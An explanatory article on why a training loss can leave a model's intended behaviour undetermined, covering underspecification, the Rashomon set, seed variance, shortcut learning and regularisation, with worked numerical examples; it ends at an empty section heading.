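# When a training loss does not fully specify the intended solution: the gap between objectives and desired behaviour in machine learning

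## What a training loss says and what it leaves open

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples instead of written rules. It is useful when people can do a task but cannot describe how they do it. The *Introduction* to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a phone that must detect a spoken wake word such as "Alexa". The microphone produces roughly 44,000 numbers a second, and nobody knows how to write a rule for deciding from those numbers whether someone said the word. But people can easily mark which recordings contain it, so developers collect a large set of marked recordings and run a procedure that searches for a program whose answers match the marks.

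The developers first choose a flexible program whose behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which the textbook compares to knobs. In a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, the parameters are mostly weights, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units. Setting all the parameters produces a model, a definite rule that takes an input and returns an output.

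Training is the search for good settings, and it needs a number that tells better settings from worse ones. A review chapter for physicists by Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), *Machine Learning*, works through an example. A particle detector registers some deposits of energy, x, and the model f has to tell whether an electron (y = 0) or a proton (y = 1) left them. For each example the squared loss is (y − f(x))², which is zero when the model is exactly right and grows with the error. The average over all n training examples is the training loss:

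training loss = (1/n) · [(y₁ − f(x₁))² + … + (yₙ − f(xₙ))²]

The usual way to reduce the loss is gradient descent. At each step, a computer calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss. It then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

A low training loss is evidence only about the training examples, since a model could in principle have stored their answers. Developers therefore set aside some examples from the same source, called held-out data, and score the finished model on them. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines the terms, a model overfits if it does well on the training examples and badly on new ones, and underfits if it does badly on both. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats a good held-out score as a guarantee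 about average performance on future data from the same source. The guarantee does not extend to data from other sources, and because it covers only an average, a model can score well while failing on some rare kind of input.

After deployment, when people start using a model, the data rarely comes from exactly the same source as the training data. Physicists, for example, train models on simulated particles because a simulator provides the right answers, then apply them to data from a real detector that the simulator imitates imperfectly. Duarte and colleagues call such a mismatch distribution shift. For general-purpose AI systems, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release tests often overstate how useful a system will be because they miss much of the complexity of real tasks.

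The intended solution is a model that behaves as its developers want in the situations where people will use it. No training loss measures that directly. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of an image classifier. Its developers want it to classify any image correctly, but they train it to misclassify as few images as possible in a particular training set.

### The loss function and the data

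The training objective is everything that training optimises. It includes at least a loss function and a choice of data, and often extra terms, called regularisers, that favour some models over others. The average loss depends on both the loss function and the data, so changing the dataset also changes the objective, though people tend to think of the loss function alone as the objective. Either one can be inadequate while the other is fine.

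The obvious loss for a model that tells electrons from protons would be the number of mistakes it makes. Gradient descent cannot use that count, because a small change to a parameter usually changes no decision and so gives no direction to move in. Developers instead use a smooth substitute such as the squared loss, which can rank models differently. Suppose there are ten protons, the target output for each is 1, and any output above 0.5 counts as "proton". A model that outputs 0.55 every time makes no mistakes and has an average squared loss of about 0.20. A model that outputs 1 for nine of them and 0.4 for the tenth makes one mistake, but its average squared loss is only 0.036.

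The data can also fall short in less visible ways. Developers commonly train a classifier on equal numbers of two classes even when one is rare in reality, and Duarte and colleagues point out that the model's probabilities then reflect the mix in the training set. Suppose such a model gives an input a 90% probability of belonging to the rare class. If that class makes up 1% of real inputs, the correct figure by Bayes' theorem is about 8%, so the model's estimate is far too high even though nothing is wrong with the loss function. Other gaps are more obvious. The *Introduction* describes a hypothetical skin cancer detector whose training images included no black skin.

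Rudner and Toner discuss Amazon's experimental tool for rating job applicants. It had plenty of training data, but the examples were resumes of people Amazon had hired in the past. After several months, the engineers found that the model gave lower ratings to resumes with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Those ratings were accurate when judged against the hiring record, but the record was a poor stand-in for the quality of the candidates. The tool is an example of a proxy objective, a measurable objective used in place of what is wanted.

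### A model with two weights

A model small enough to check by hand has the same gap. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, and predicts

w1·x1 + w2·x2

where w1 and w2 are its only parameters. There is a single training example, x = (2, 1), with target 2. The training loss is therefore (2·w1 + w2 − 2)², and every pair of weights with 2·w1 + w2 = 2 brings it to zero. On a graph with w1 on one axis and w2 on the other, those pairs form a straight line. The pairs (1, 0), (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 2) all lie on it.

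Suppose x1 and x2 are readings from two sensors, and the developers know the first will be unreliable in use. They intend the weights (0, 2), which ignore it. In deployment the first sensor fails and reads 0 while the second gives the same reading as in training, so the model receives the input (0, 1), for which the correct output is still 2.

| Weights (w1, w2) | Training loss | Prediction on (4, 2), target 4 | Prediction on (0, 1), right answer 2 |
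|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0 | 4 | 0.4 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Held-out data, covered in the third column, will not separate the three pairs if the sensors always moved together while the developers were collecting data, so that x1 was always twice x2. Every held-out input then has the form (2k, k), and all three pairs give the correct output. The tie is also harmless in deployment until an input breaks this pattern, either because a sensor fails or because the proportion changes.

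### Ties, wrong rankings and failed search

When a trained model misbehaves in use, at least three different things may have gone wrong with the training.

In the two-weight model, the intended solution ties for the best score with many unwanted ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with similar scores on data from the training source, and they note that this becomes a problem when those models behave differently elsewhere. The score allows the procedure to return (0, 2) but does not require it.

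An objective is misspecified if it ranks an unwanted solution above the intended one, which is worse than leaving them tied. A second training example, x = (1, 0) with target 1, recorded when the second sensor picked up nothing, produces such a ranking. The pair (1, 0) fits both examples perfectly, while (0.8, 0.4) has an average loss of 0.02 and the intended (0, 2) has 0.5. The pair that relies most on the failing first sensor therefore has the lowest loss.

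D'Amour and colleagues cite a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, so the ink carried real information, and the best-scoring model on that data had to use it. In deployment, the model is supposed to help with the diagnosis, so there is no reason to expect ink around the lesion.

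Repeated training gives a rough way to tell whether an objective ranks the wrong model above the intended one or merely ties them. If it ranks the wrong model higher, two runs that differ only in their random starting point should show the same defect. If the models tie, the runs can score alike and still behave quite differently in use. Developers can get the intended solution without worsening the score when there is a tie, but when the ranking is wrong they must either accept a worse score (0.5 instead of 0 in the example) or change the objective.

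The remaining possibility is that training never reached a low loss. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, separates three questions: whether the chosen family contains a good model, whether training finds it, and whether it does well on new data. Training can stall at a local minimum, a setting where the loss is lower than at nearby settings but not the lowest overall.

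It can also fail in simpler ways. If gradient descent starts from (0, 0) on the original two-weight problem with a step size of 0.2 (the number that multiplies each adjustment), the first step moves the weights to (1.6, 0.8), which predicts 4 where the target is 2. The second step returns them to (0, 0). The weights alternate between those two points forever, and the loss stays at 4. Any smaller positive step size would converge.

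When a search fails to find a model with a low training loss, the failure is visible in the loss, and a better optimiser or a more suitable family of models can fix it. But a model can have an excellent loss and still be the wrong one, because the loss scores it the same as the intended model (a tie) or better (a wrong ranking). A better optimiser does not resolve a tie, and it finds the wrong model more reliably when the ranking is wrong. The phrase "a gap between the objective and the desired behaviour" refers to these two failures.

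### Hadamard's conditions

Mathematicians met the problem of ties long before machine learning, in what they call inverse problems, where the task is to recover a cause from its measured effects. A CT scanner, for instance, has to reconstruct the inside of a body from the X-rays that came through it. In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out what such a problem needs in order to be well-posed. Bednarski and Roith (2025), in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, give the conditions as follows:

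1. A solution exists for any data.
2. The solution is unique.
3. The solution changes continuously with the data, so that a small enough change in the measurements makes only a small change in the answer.

A problem that violates any of these conditions is ill-posed. Learning from examples can be seen as an inverse problem, where the training targets are the measurements and the weights are what must be recovered. *Learning from Examples as an Inverse Problem* (De Vito, Rosasco and colleagues, 2005) formalizes this correspondence for the squared loss.

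In the original two-weight problem, with its single example, the loss has a minimum because a whole line of weight pairs reaches zero. It would have a minimum even if the data were contradictory. If the input (2, 1) appeared twice, with targets 2 and 3, no pair could fit both, but the average loss would be lowest along the line 2·w1 + w2 = 2.5.

Uniqueness is the condition that fails, because there are two unknowns and only one equation. This is the textbook form of non-uniqueness in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (2025).

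Continuity is hard to define when the solution is not unique, because there is no single solution to follow. *A Mosco sufficient condition for intrinsic stability of non-unique convex Empirical Risk* (2026) instead states the condition for the whole set of solutions. By that standard, the two-weight problem is stable under a small error in its target. If the target moves from 2 to 2.1, the line of solutions moves by less than 0.05. But a training run returns only one pair of weights, and the loss does not require the pair returned for 2.1 to be near the pair returned for 2.

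More data can make the solution unique without making it reliable. De Vito and colleagues remark that in problems with finitely many unknowns, a unique solution always varies continuously with the data but may be too sensitive to be useful in practice. Suppose the two-weight model gets a second example that nearly repeats the first, x = (2, 1.01). If its target is 2, the only exact fit is (1, 0), which nobody wanted. If its target is 2.02, the only exact fit is (0, 2), the intended solution. A one per cent change in one measurement therefore switches the exact fit from one pair of weights to the other. In both cases, the pair that doesn't fit exactly has an average loss of just 0.0002, so the two are still practically tied. This is a good reason to define underspecification by similar rather than identical scores, as D'Amour and colleagues do.

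A well-posed problem may still be the wrong one to solve. The training set that produced the wrong ranking, (2, 1) with target 2 and (1, 0) with target 1, meets all three conditions. It has exactly one solution, the weights (1, 0), and changing either target by 0.02 changes each weight by at most 0.04. Yet with these weights, the model predicts 0 as soon as the first sensor fails.

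## Why many solutions can fit the data equally well

The original two-weight model has two unknowns and one equation, so its perfect solutions form a line. Adding any multiple of (1, −2) to the weights moves them along this line. On the training input (2, 1), this changes the prediction by the same multiple of 2·1 + 1·(−2) = 0, so the loss does not change. Subtracting (1, −2) from the weights (1, 0) gives the intended pair (0, 2).

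The same thing happens in any linear model with more weights than examples. Write the n training inputs as the rows of a table X with p columns, one per weight, so that Xw lists the model's predictions. The null space of X is the set of all directions v with Xv = 0. For any number t,

X(w + t·v) = Xw + t·Xv = Xw

Adding a vector from the null space of the data matrix to a linear model's weights does not change any training prediction, or any loss computed from those predictions. With p weights and n training examples, this null space has at least p − n dimensions. A model with 1,000 weights and 100 training examples can therefore change in at least 900 independent directions without affecting the loss.

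The prediction on a new input x changes by t·(v·x). For held-out inputs of the form (2k, k), v·x = 0, so these inputs could not distinguish the three weight pairs. For the input (0, 1), from the day the first sensor fails, v·x = −2, so the prediction changes by −2t.

Like a linear model, a trained neural network can have many nearby weight settings that give almost the same outputs. *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a network's outputs change as its weights change. For small weight changes, this depends on the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives. In trained networks, this matrix typically has a few directions in which the outputs change quickly and very many in which they hardly change. The method takes a small step in one of these flat directions, retrains briefly to restore the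 original outputs, and repeats.

Huang and colleagues tried this on small networks that had to remember three bits. The original networks stored the eight possible memories as eight fixed points, internal states that don't change when no input arrives. After a long walk, one network still gave the right outputs, but its internal state now kept drifting within eight separate regions. The researchers steered other walks to make the networks as different as possible from the originals. Those networks also solved the task more than 99.9% of the time, but one recovered less well from disturbances and another gradually lost its memories over long waits.

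Many flat directions in the loss are harmless. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output the same for every input. Both parameter settings compute the same function, so it doesn't matter which one training returns.

### Features that can stand in for each other

Several solutions can fit the data equally well even when there are more examples than weights. If one input is always twice another, the inputs are collinear, and each new example repeats an equation that the model already satisfies. Real inputs are more often nearly collinear, like the earlier training inputs (2, 1) and (2, 1.01). When both targets are 2, moving the weights t steps along (1, −2) from the exact fit (1, 0) raises the average loss by only 0.0002·t².

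Genetics has this problem on a large scale. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up weighted contributions from many genetic variants. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so many variants are nearly collinear, and it is hard to tell the variant that affects the trait from those inherited with it. Geneticists commonly cluster the variants and keep one from each cluster.

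D'Amour and colleagues (2020, final version 2022) built 1,000 genetic scores to predict the pressure inside the eye. Each score used a different choice of variants to represent groups of variants that tend to be inherited together. The training population was mostly British. The scores were about equally accurate on a British test group, but their accuracy varied much more on a "non-British" group. The rank correlation between the two accuracies was 0.135, where 1 would mean the scores ranked in the same order on both groups and 0 would mean the orders were unrelated. Choosing the best score on British data was therefore close to choosing at random for the non-British group. A likely reason is that variants usually inherited together in one population may not be in another.

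### The near-optimal set

Exact ties are rare in cases like these, so a useful definition needs a tolerance. Let H be the family of models under consideration, L(h) the average loss of a model h, and h* the best model in the family. For a tolerance ε ≥ 0, the near-optimal set is

R(ε) = { h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε }

This set is also known as the Rashomon set. According to *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), the statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term "Rashomon effect" in 2001 for the existence of many different models that perform a task about equally well. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) credits the formal set to Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019). *A 6 or a 9?* (Zuin and Veloso, 2025) measures the tolerance from a chosen reference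 model instead of the best one, and definitions also differ in whether L is the loss on training data, on held-out data or on the whole population.

In the nearly collinear example, a tolerance of 0.001 admits every pair of weights within 2.2 steps of (1, 0) along (1, −2), in either direction. The intended pair, (0, 2), is only one step away. The admitted pairs form an ellipse about 500 times as long as it is wide, so the data constrain one combination of the weights very tightly and another hardly at all.

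Researchers cannot list every near-optimal solution for a neural network, so they usually train the same network many times and keep the runs with good scores. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the result an empirical Rashomon set, because it contains only models that the chosen training procedures can reach. These models may make different predictions, or they may make similar predictions using different features.

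Repeated training can miss many of the solutions that fit the data. Chak and Anderson (2026), in *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*, trained ten networks on gene activity in breast tumours and listed the 25 genes with the largest input weights in each. Nine genes were on all ten lists, and a biologist might well have concluded that these were essential. But when they trained three more networks with a penalty for overlap with the lists of earlier models, the three new lists had no gene in common.

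These networks had test accuracies of 82%, 78% and 81%, against an average of 80% for the original ten. The third is a doubtful case because it did far worse on another part of its training objective, a term that discourages reliance on many genes. But the first two are enough, since no gene is on both of their lists. For each of the nine "essential" genes, there is therefore a model of similar accuracy that does not have it among its top 25. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out, even a perfectly faithful explanation of a model describes one arbitrary member of the set.

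### Situations missing from the data

A model can have only two parameters and plenty of data and still leave the important question open. D'Amour and colleagues show this with a standard model of an epidemic. It divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infected and R who have recovered:

dS/dt = −β·S·I/N

dI/dt = β·S·I/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were still susceptible, and D is the average length of an infection in days. The task is to learn β and D from early case counts and then predict the rest of the epidemic.

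Early on almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)·I

Cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and we can estimate only that difference from the early counts. The rate is 3/28 per day both when β = 1/4 and D = 7 (1/4 − 1/7) and when β = 1/7 and D = 28 (1/7 − 1/28), so in both cases the number of infected people doubles about every six and a half days.

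The later course depends on a different combination, the reproduction number R₀ = β·D, which is how many people one infected person infects in total at the start. It is 1.75 for the first pair and 4 for the second. To find the peak, divide the second equation by the first, which removes time:

dI/dS = −1 + N/(R₀·S)

Integrating from the start, where S ≈ N and I ≈ 0, gives

I/N = 1 − S/N + ln(S/N)/R₀

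Infections peak when dI/dt = 0, which happens at S/N = 1/R₀. Putting that in gives

peak share infected = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀

| | β = 0.25, D = 7 | β = 1/7, D = 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 3/28 | 3/28 |
| Reproduction number R₀ | 1.75 | 4 |
| Share still susceptible at the peak | 57% | 25% |
| Share infected at the peak | 11% | 40% |

A health service would need nearly four times as many hospital beds in one case as in the other. The pair that a fitting procedure returns depends on details such as where its search begins.

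The two solutions fit the data almost, but not exactly, equally well. Once 1% of the population has caught the disease, the growth rates have fallen to 0.1046 and 0.1057 per day, a gap that ordinary noise in case counts would hide. Counting the early cases more often would hardly help. Finding out how long patients stay infected would show which solution is right, because if D is 7, a growth rate of 3/28 requires β to be 0.25.

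### Models that differ only in their random seed

Large neural networks have millions or billions of parameters, and there is no formula for finding all the solutions that fit the training data equally well. An easy way to look for some of them is to retrain the network with a different random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and usually the order of the training examples.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On corrupted versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was about 2.4 points for heavily pixelated ones, over twenty times as large, but only about 0.3 for brightened ones. The ordinary test scores therefore did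 not show which corruptions would make the copies' accuracy differ widely.

When several models score almost equally well on held-out data, the small differences between their scores are mostly due to chance, so picking the highest scorer is not a reliable way to choose among them. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which examines medical models, reports that near-optimal models' scores on one held-out sample poorly predicted their scores on another.

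*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports a much larger spread among transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Yang and Park trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. The training text made statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but identified each city only by a code, so a model had to work out the map for itself. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, on the narrower task of giving the angle between two lines joining cities. The four cities in each example were either all in the Americas or all outside. They tested the models on questions that mixed the two regions.

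The losses from the initial training were all within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 models reached 30%, and just two of those were among the 27 with the lowest loss, so picking models by loss would have missed most of them. Accuracy on the familiar kind of question would not have identified them either, because the median model got 89% of those questions right and most models still failed on the mixed ones.

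Yang and Park also looked for the cause by training a model that had done badly to imitate the internal activity of one of the best. After fine-tuning, its accuracy on mixed questions rose from about 7% to 28%. Training it to imitate the better model's outputs made no such difference. The two models already gave much the same answers on ordinary training text, so those outputs contained little information about how the models differed.

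These were tiny models trained on artificial data. For real text, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the training data came in the same order. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) offers some evidence that size reduces such differences. It compared the word probabilities of models trained from different seeds and found that larger models became more similar late in training, while smaller ones never did. But agreement came faster and more reliably on frequent words, so the models still differed most on rare words, which gave them the fewest examples to learn from.

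### Shortcuts

In shortcut learning, a model relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. A typical example is the surgical ink around skin lesions. If the skin alone shows enough to make the diagnosis, a model that uses the ink and one that ignores it can fit the data equally well. If it doesn't, the model that uses the ink can fit better, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure.

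Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of skin lesions, and doctors put ink around every cancerous lesion and no others. If the skin alone shows which lesions are cancerous, a model that examines the skin and a model that looks for ink both get all 1,000 right, so training might produce either. Now suppose that 100 of the lesions are ambiguous in a photograph, so a model that examines only the skin can get at most 950 right, while the model that looks for ink still gets all 1,000.

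In that second situation, another 10,000 photographs from the same clinics would not help. The developers could instead crop out the ink or photograph lesions before anyone marks them. Accuracy would then drop to 95%, which is what the photographs can support without the ink.

### What more data can do

More data can distinguish between models that fit equally well only if those models make different predictions on the new examples. In the two-weight model, a million further examples of the form (2k, k) do not change the null space. A single example with input (0, 1) and target 2 forces w2 = 2 and therefore w1 = 0, which is the intended solution.

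In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on π0, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations in which one camera viewpoint always came with one instruction and a second viewpoint with another. When they swapped the viewpoints, the arm succeeded 20% of the time and often ignored the instruction, doing the task that belonged to the viewpoint instead. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, success rose to 75% and the arm no longer confused the tasks in this way.

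The new demonstrations do not logically rule out the shortcut. A model could follow the instruction whenever it mentions the third object, rely on the viewpoint otherwise, and still fit every demonstration, because none of them paired the original instructions with the swapped viewpoints. The extra data must have worked by making "follow the instruction" the easier rule to learn, so the result also depended on the inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a training procedure favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

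Adding the wrong kind of variety to training data can do harm. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, a smaller robot model's success rate on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero. The viewpoint still identified the task, and more precisely than before.

They explain the general pattern with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a dataset consists of two equally large collections that share no viewpoints and no tasks, while within each collection viewpoint and task are independent. The viewpoint then reveals which collection an example comes from, which is worth exactly one bit about the task. Dividing by the average uncertainty about viewpoint and task gives

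normalised mutual information = 4/(C + 4)

where C is the sum of the uncertainties (entropies) of viewpoint and task within the two collections. With one viewpoint and one task in each, C = 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint reveals everything. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, C = 8 and the result is 1/3. The shortcut gets less useful as variety grows, but the one bit remains until the collections overlap.

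Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, varied the diversity of training text in a more controlled way. They generated artificial text by placing 100 facts, each a pair of symbols, in ten templates that differed in filler, fact position, or both. Each fact appeared in one to nine templates. The total number of appearances stayed about the same, so only the variety changed.

Every model eventually recalled the facts perfectly in the templates where it had seen them. Recall in other templates depended on how the templates differed. If the position of the fact varied, models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates did badly in the others, even with longer training. If the position was fixed and only the filler varied, low variety only slowed learning. After 3,000 training steps, a moderate level of variety gave the best recall in new templates, and the most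 varied data caught up only later.

Behnia and colleagues leave open whether variety removes the unwanted solutions or just makes the good ones easier to find. A model that recalls facts in all ten templates also fits text that uses only some of them, so good solutions exist even at the lowest variety. In one test, the researchers took the layers that read and write symbols from a model trained on varied text, froze them, and trained the rest on text with one template per fact. After 10,000 steps, recall in unseen templates was 89%, compared with 48% for ordinary training on that text.

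Training on a fact in nine templates rules out solutions such as "recall this fact only in template 1". But a sufficiently flexible model could still fit every training example while treating the tenth template as an exception. Variety therefore rules out many unwanted solutions but not all, and the inductive bias determines which of the remaining solutions the model learns.

Some benefits of varied training data have little to do with ties between solutions that fit the data equally well. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) fine-tuned two versions of the language model OLMo3-7B on equal numbers of correct worked solutions from the same pool, one on varied solutions and the other on similar ones. Both versions then went through the same reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the successful attempts.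 On types of puzzle absent from the worked solutions, the share of problems solved within eight attempts was 16.9 percentage points higher for the version trained on varied solutions.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the varied version explored better. Their form of reinforcement learning gets no signal from a problem when all attempts succeed or all fail, and the varied version produced mixed results on 35 of 64 problems, compared with 30 for the less varied one. That difference is thin evidence. *Forge* (2026) provides even weaker evidence that variety helps. Training on ten tasks instead of three, with less data per task, gave a score of 53.6 instead of 53.0 on unfamiliar problems, which mainly suggests that spreading the data out did no harm.

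The timing of the data can also matter. Yang and Park trained some models on text that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, so these models learned two separate maps, with little to determine how the two fitted together. The researchers then added the missing kind of statement for all seven of the original tasks, but this did not join the maps. On mixed questions, none of 25 runs passed the accuracy threshold, whereas 62 of the 278 ordinary models had passed it.

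## Adding preferences with extra terms in the loss

When several models fit the training data equally well, developers can favour one kind by adding a term to the training loss:

training objective = L(w) + λ·Ω(w)

Training minimises L(w) + λΩ(w), where L is the training loss, w is the weights, and Ω is the regulariser, or penalty, which is large for weights the developers want to avoid. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the loss. At λ = 0.1, a change that lowers the penalty by 1 reduces the total if it raises the loss by less than 0.1. At λ = 0 only the fit to the data matters, and at a very large λ the data have little effect. The KL penalty, which keeps a fine-tuned language model close to a reference model, also has this form.

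If λ is positive but tiny, the penalty acts as a tie-breaker. The model fits the data almost as well as it would without the penalty, and among the models with the lowest loss, training selects the one with the lowest penalty.

### Three penalties on the two-weight model

In the two-weight model, every pair of weights on the line 2·w1 + w2 = 2 fits the single training example. The developers intend (0, 2) because the first sensor will be unreliable.

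Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, so the objective is

(2·w1 + w2 − 2)² + λ·(w1² + w2²)

Let r = 2 − 2·w1 − w2, the amount by which the prediction falls short of the target. At the minimum both derivatives are zero, which gives λ·w1 = 2r and λ·w2 = r. The first weight is therefore twice the second, whatever λ is. Putting w1 = 2·w2 back into the second equation gives

w1 = 4/(5 + λ), w2 = 2/(5 + λ)

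As λ shrinks to zero, the weights approach (0.8, 0.4), the point on the line closest to (0, 0).

For a linear model with inputs X and targets y, ridge regression on the sum of squared errors has the solution w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix in brackets has an inverse for every positive λ, so there is exactly one solution. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, note that ridge regression is also called Tikhonov regularisation in work on ill-posed problems.

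That solution is also more stable. With the nearly identical inputs (2, 1) and (2, 1.01), a one per cent change in one target switched the exact fit from (1, 0) to (0, 2). If we add a ridge penalty with λ = 0.005 to the average loss, the same change moves the weights only from (0.798, 0.399) to (0.798, 0.409). Ridge regression restores uniqueness and continuity, Hadamard's second and third conditions, but neither of its answers is the intended one.

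The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values, |w1| + |w2|. When λ is tiny, the weights stay on the line, so w2 = 2 − 2·w1. For negative w1, the penalty is more than 2. Between w1 = 0 and w1 = 1, it is w1 + (2 − 2·w1) = 2 − w1, which falls as w1 grows. Beyond w1 = 1, w2 is negative and the penalty is 3·w1 − 2, which rises, so the minimum is at (1, 0).

The reason is geometric. As *Finite-sample and asymptotic analysis of generalization ability* (2016) points out, the weights that keep the lasso penalty below a given limit form a diamond. Its corners lie on the axes, and as the diamond grows, it usually first meets the line of solutions at a corner, where one weight is zero. This makes the lasso useful for discarding features, but here it discards the only reliable one.

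The weighted penalty 100·w1² + w2² strongly discourages reliance on the first sensor. Setting the derivatives to zero now gives 100·λ·w1 = 2r and λ·w2 = r, so w2 = 50·w1. On the line, 52·w1 = 2, so the weights are (1/26, 50/26), or about (0.04, 1.92).

| Penalty, with tiny λ | Weights | Prediction when the first sensor fails (right answer 2) |
|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| \|w1\| + \|w2\| | (1, 0) | 0 |
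| 100·w1² + w2² | (0.04, 1.92) | 1.92 |

Only the weighted penalty includes what the developers know about the sensors. The lasso and ridge penalties favour the first sensor because its reading is twice as large as the second's, so a smaller weight on it has the same effect. If the first sensor reported in units four times as big, giving 0.5 instead of 2, the lasso would return the intended (0, 2) by luck, and ridge regression would return (0.8, 1.6).

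### Choosing λ

Developers usually choose λ by cross-validation, the benchmark method in *Estimation of variance components, heritability and the ridge penalty* (2019). They split the training data into several parts, often five or ten. For each candidate λ, they leave out each part in turn, train on the rest, and add up the squared errors on the parts left out. They then keep the λ with the smallest total.

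Choosing λ this way finds a good compromise between fitting noise and ignoring the data, but it tests λ only on the kinds of input in the dataset. Timmermans and Alvarez define the optimal λ as the one with the lowest expected squared error on new data from the same source. They calculate the error at the training inputs as a sum with one term for each direction in which those inputs vary, so the sum has no term for the null space, where the ties are.

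In the two-weight model, held-out inputs have the form (2k, k), and the prediction for them is k·(2·w1 + w2). All three penalties therefore give a perfect held-out score when λ is tiny. So does w1² + 100·w2², which favours the unreliable sensor. The developers cannot use held-out data to choose among these penalties.

When the objective ranks the wrong model above the intended one, cross-validation favours too weak a penalty. Suppose the training inputs are (2, 1) and (1, 0), with targets 2 and 1, which the weights (1, 0) fit perfectly. If we penalise only the first weight by adding λ·w1² to the average loss, the solution is w1 = 1/(1 + 2λ) and w2 = 2 − 2·w1. At λ = 50 the weights are (0.01, 1.98), close to what the developers intend, but the average loss is 0.49. Cross-validation on data of the same kind would select λ = 0, which gives the weights (1, 0). The developers would have to set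 λ by judgement or collect readings from a failing sensor.

A weight like the 100 above has to come from someone's knowledge of the task. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) discusses LLM-Lasso, which uses a language model to rate each feature's importance and builds the ratings into the lasso penalty. Cross-validation then determines how strongly the ratings affect the penalty. Because cross-validation results vary by chance, the method can rely on the ratings too much.

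### Penalties as prior beliefs

A penalty can also be read as a statement about probability. Before looking at the data, give each setting of the weights a prior probability p(w). By Bayes' theorem, the probability of w given the data is proportional to p(data | w)·p(w), and taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log p(w | data) = −log p(data | w) − log p(w) + constant

The first term on the right corresponds to the loss and the second to the penalty, so minimising the objective finds the most probable weights. If the targets contain Gaussian noise with variance σ², the first term is the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ². If each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ², the second is the sum of squared weights divided by 2τ². Multiplying both by 2σ² gives ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ². The lasso corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp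 peak at zero.

Giving the weights different prior variances produces a weighted penalty. *EM algorithm for generalized Ridge regression with spatial covariates* (2022) explains that, in general, the matrix of penalty weights is the inverse of the prior covariance matrix. The penalty 100·w1² + w2² therefore corresponds to a prior in which the standard deviation of w1 is a tenth of that of w2.

A prior usually matters less as data accumulate, because every example adds to the sum of squared errors while the penalty stays the same. But moving the weights within the null space never changes the errors, so the prior still determines the solution there, even after a million examples. If the loss ranked the solutions wrongly, a prior against the first sensor would fade as evidence for that sensor accumulated. To keep the weights near (0, 2), the developers would have to strengthen the penalty in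 proportion to the size of the dataset. Such a penalty is better understood as a requirement for future use than as a belief about the training data.

Keeping only the most probable weights also discards information about how uncertain a prediction is. With a ridge prior of variance 1 and no noise, every pair of weights on the line remains possible. All of these pairs predict 4 for the input (4, 2). For (0, 1), where the first sensor is dead, their predictions have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.89. The most probable pair, (0.8, 0.4), also predicts 0.4 but doesn't show this spread.

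### Penalties and hard constraints

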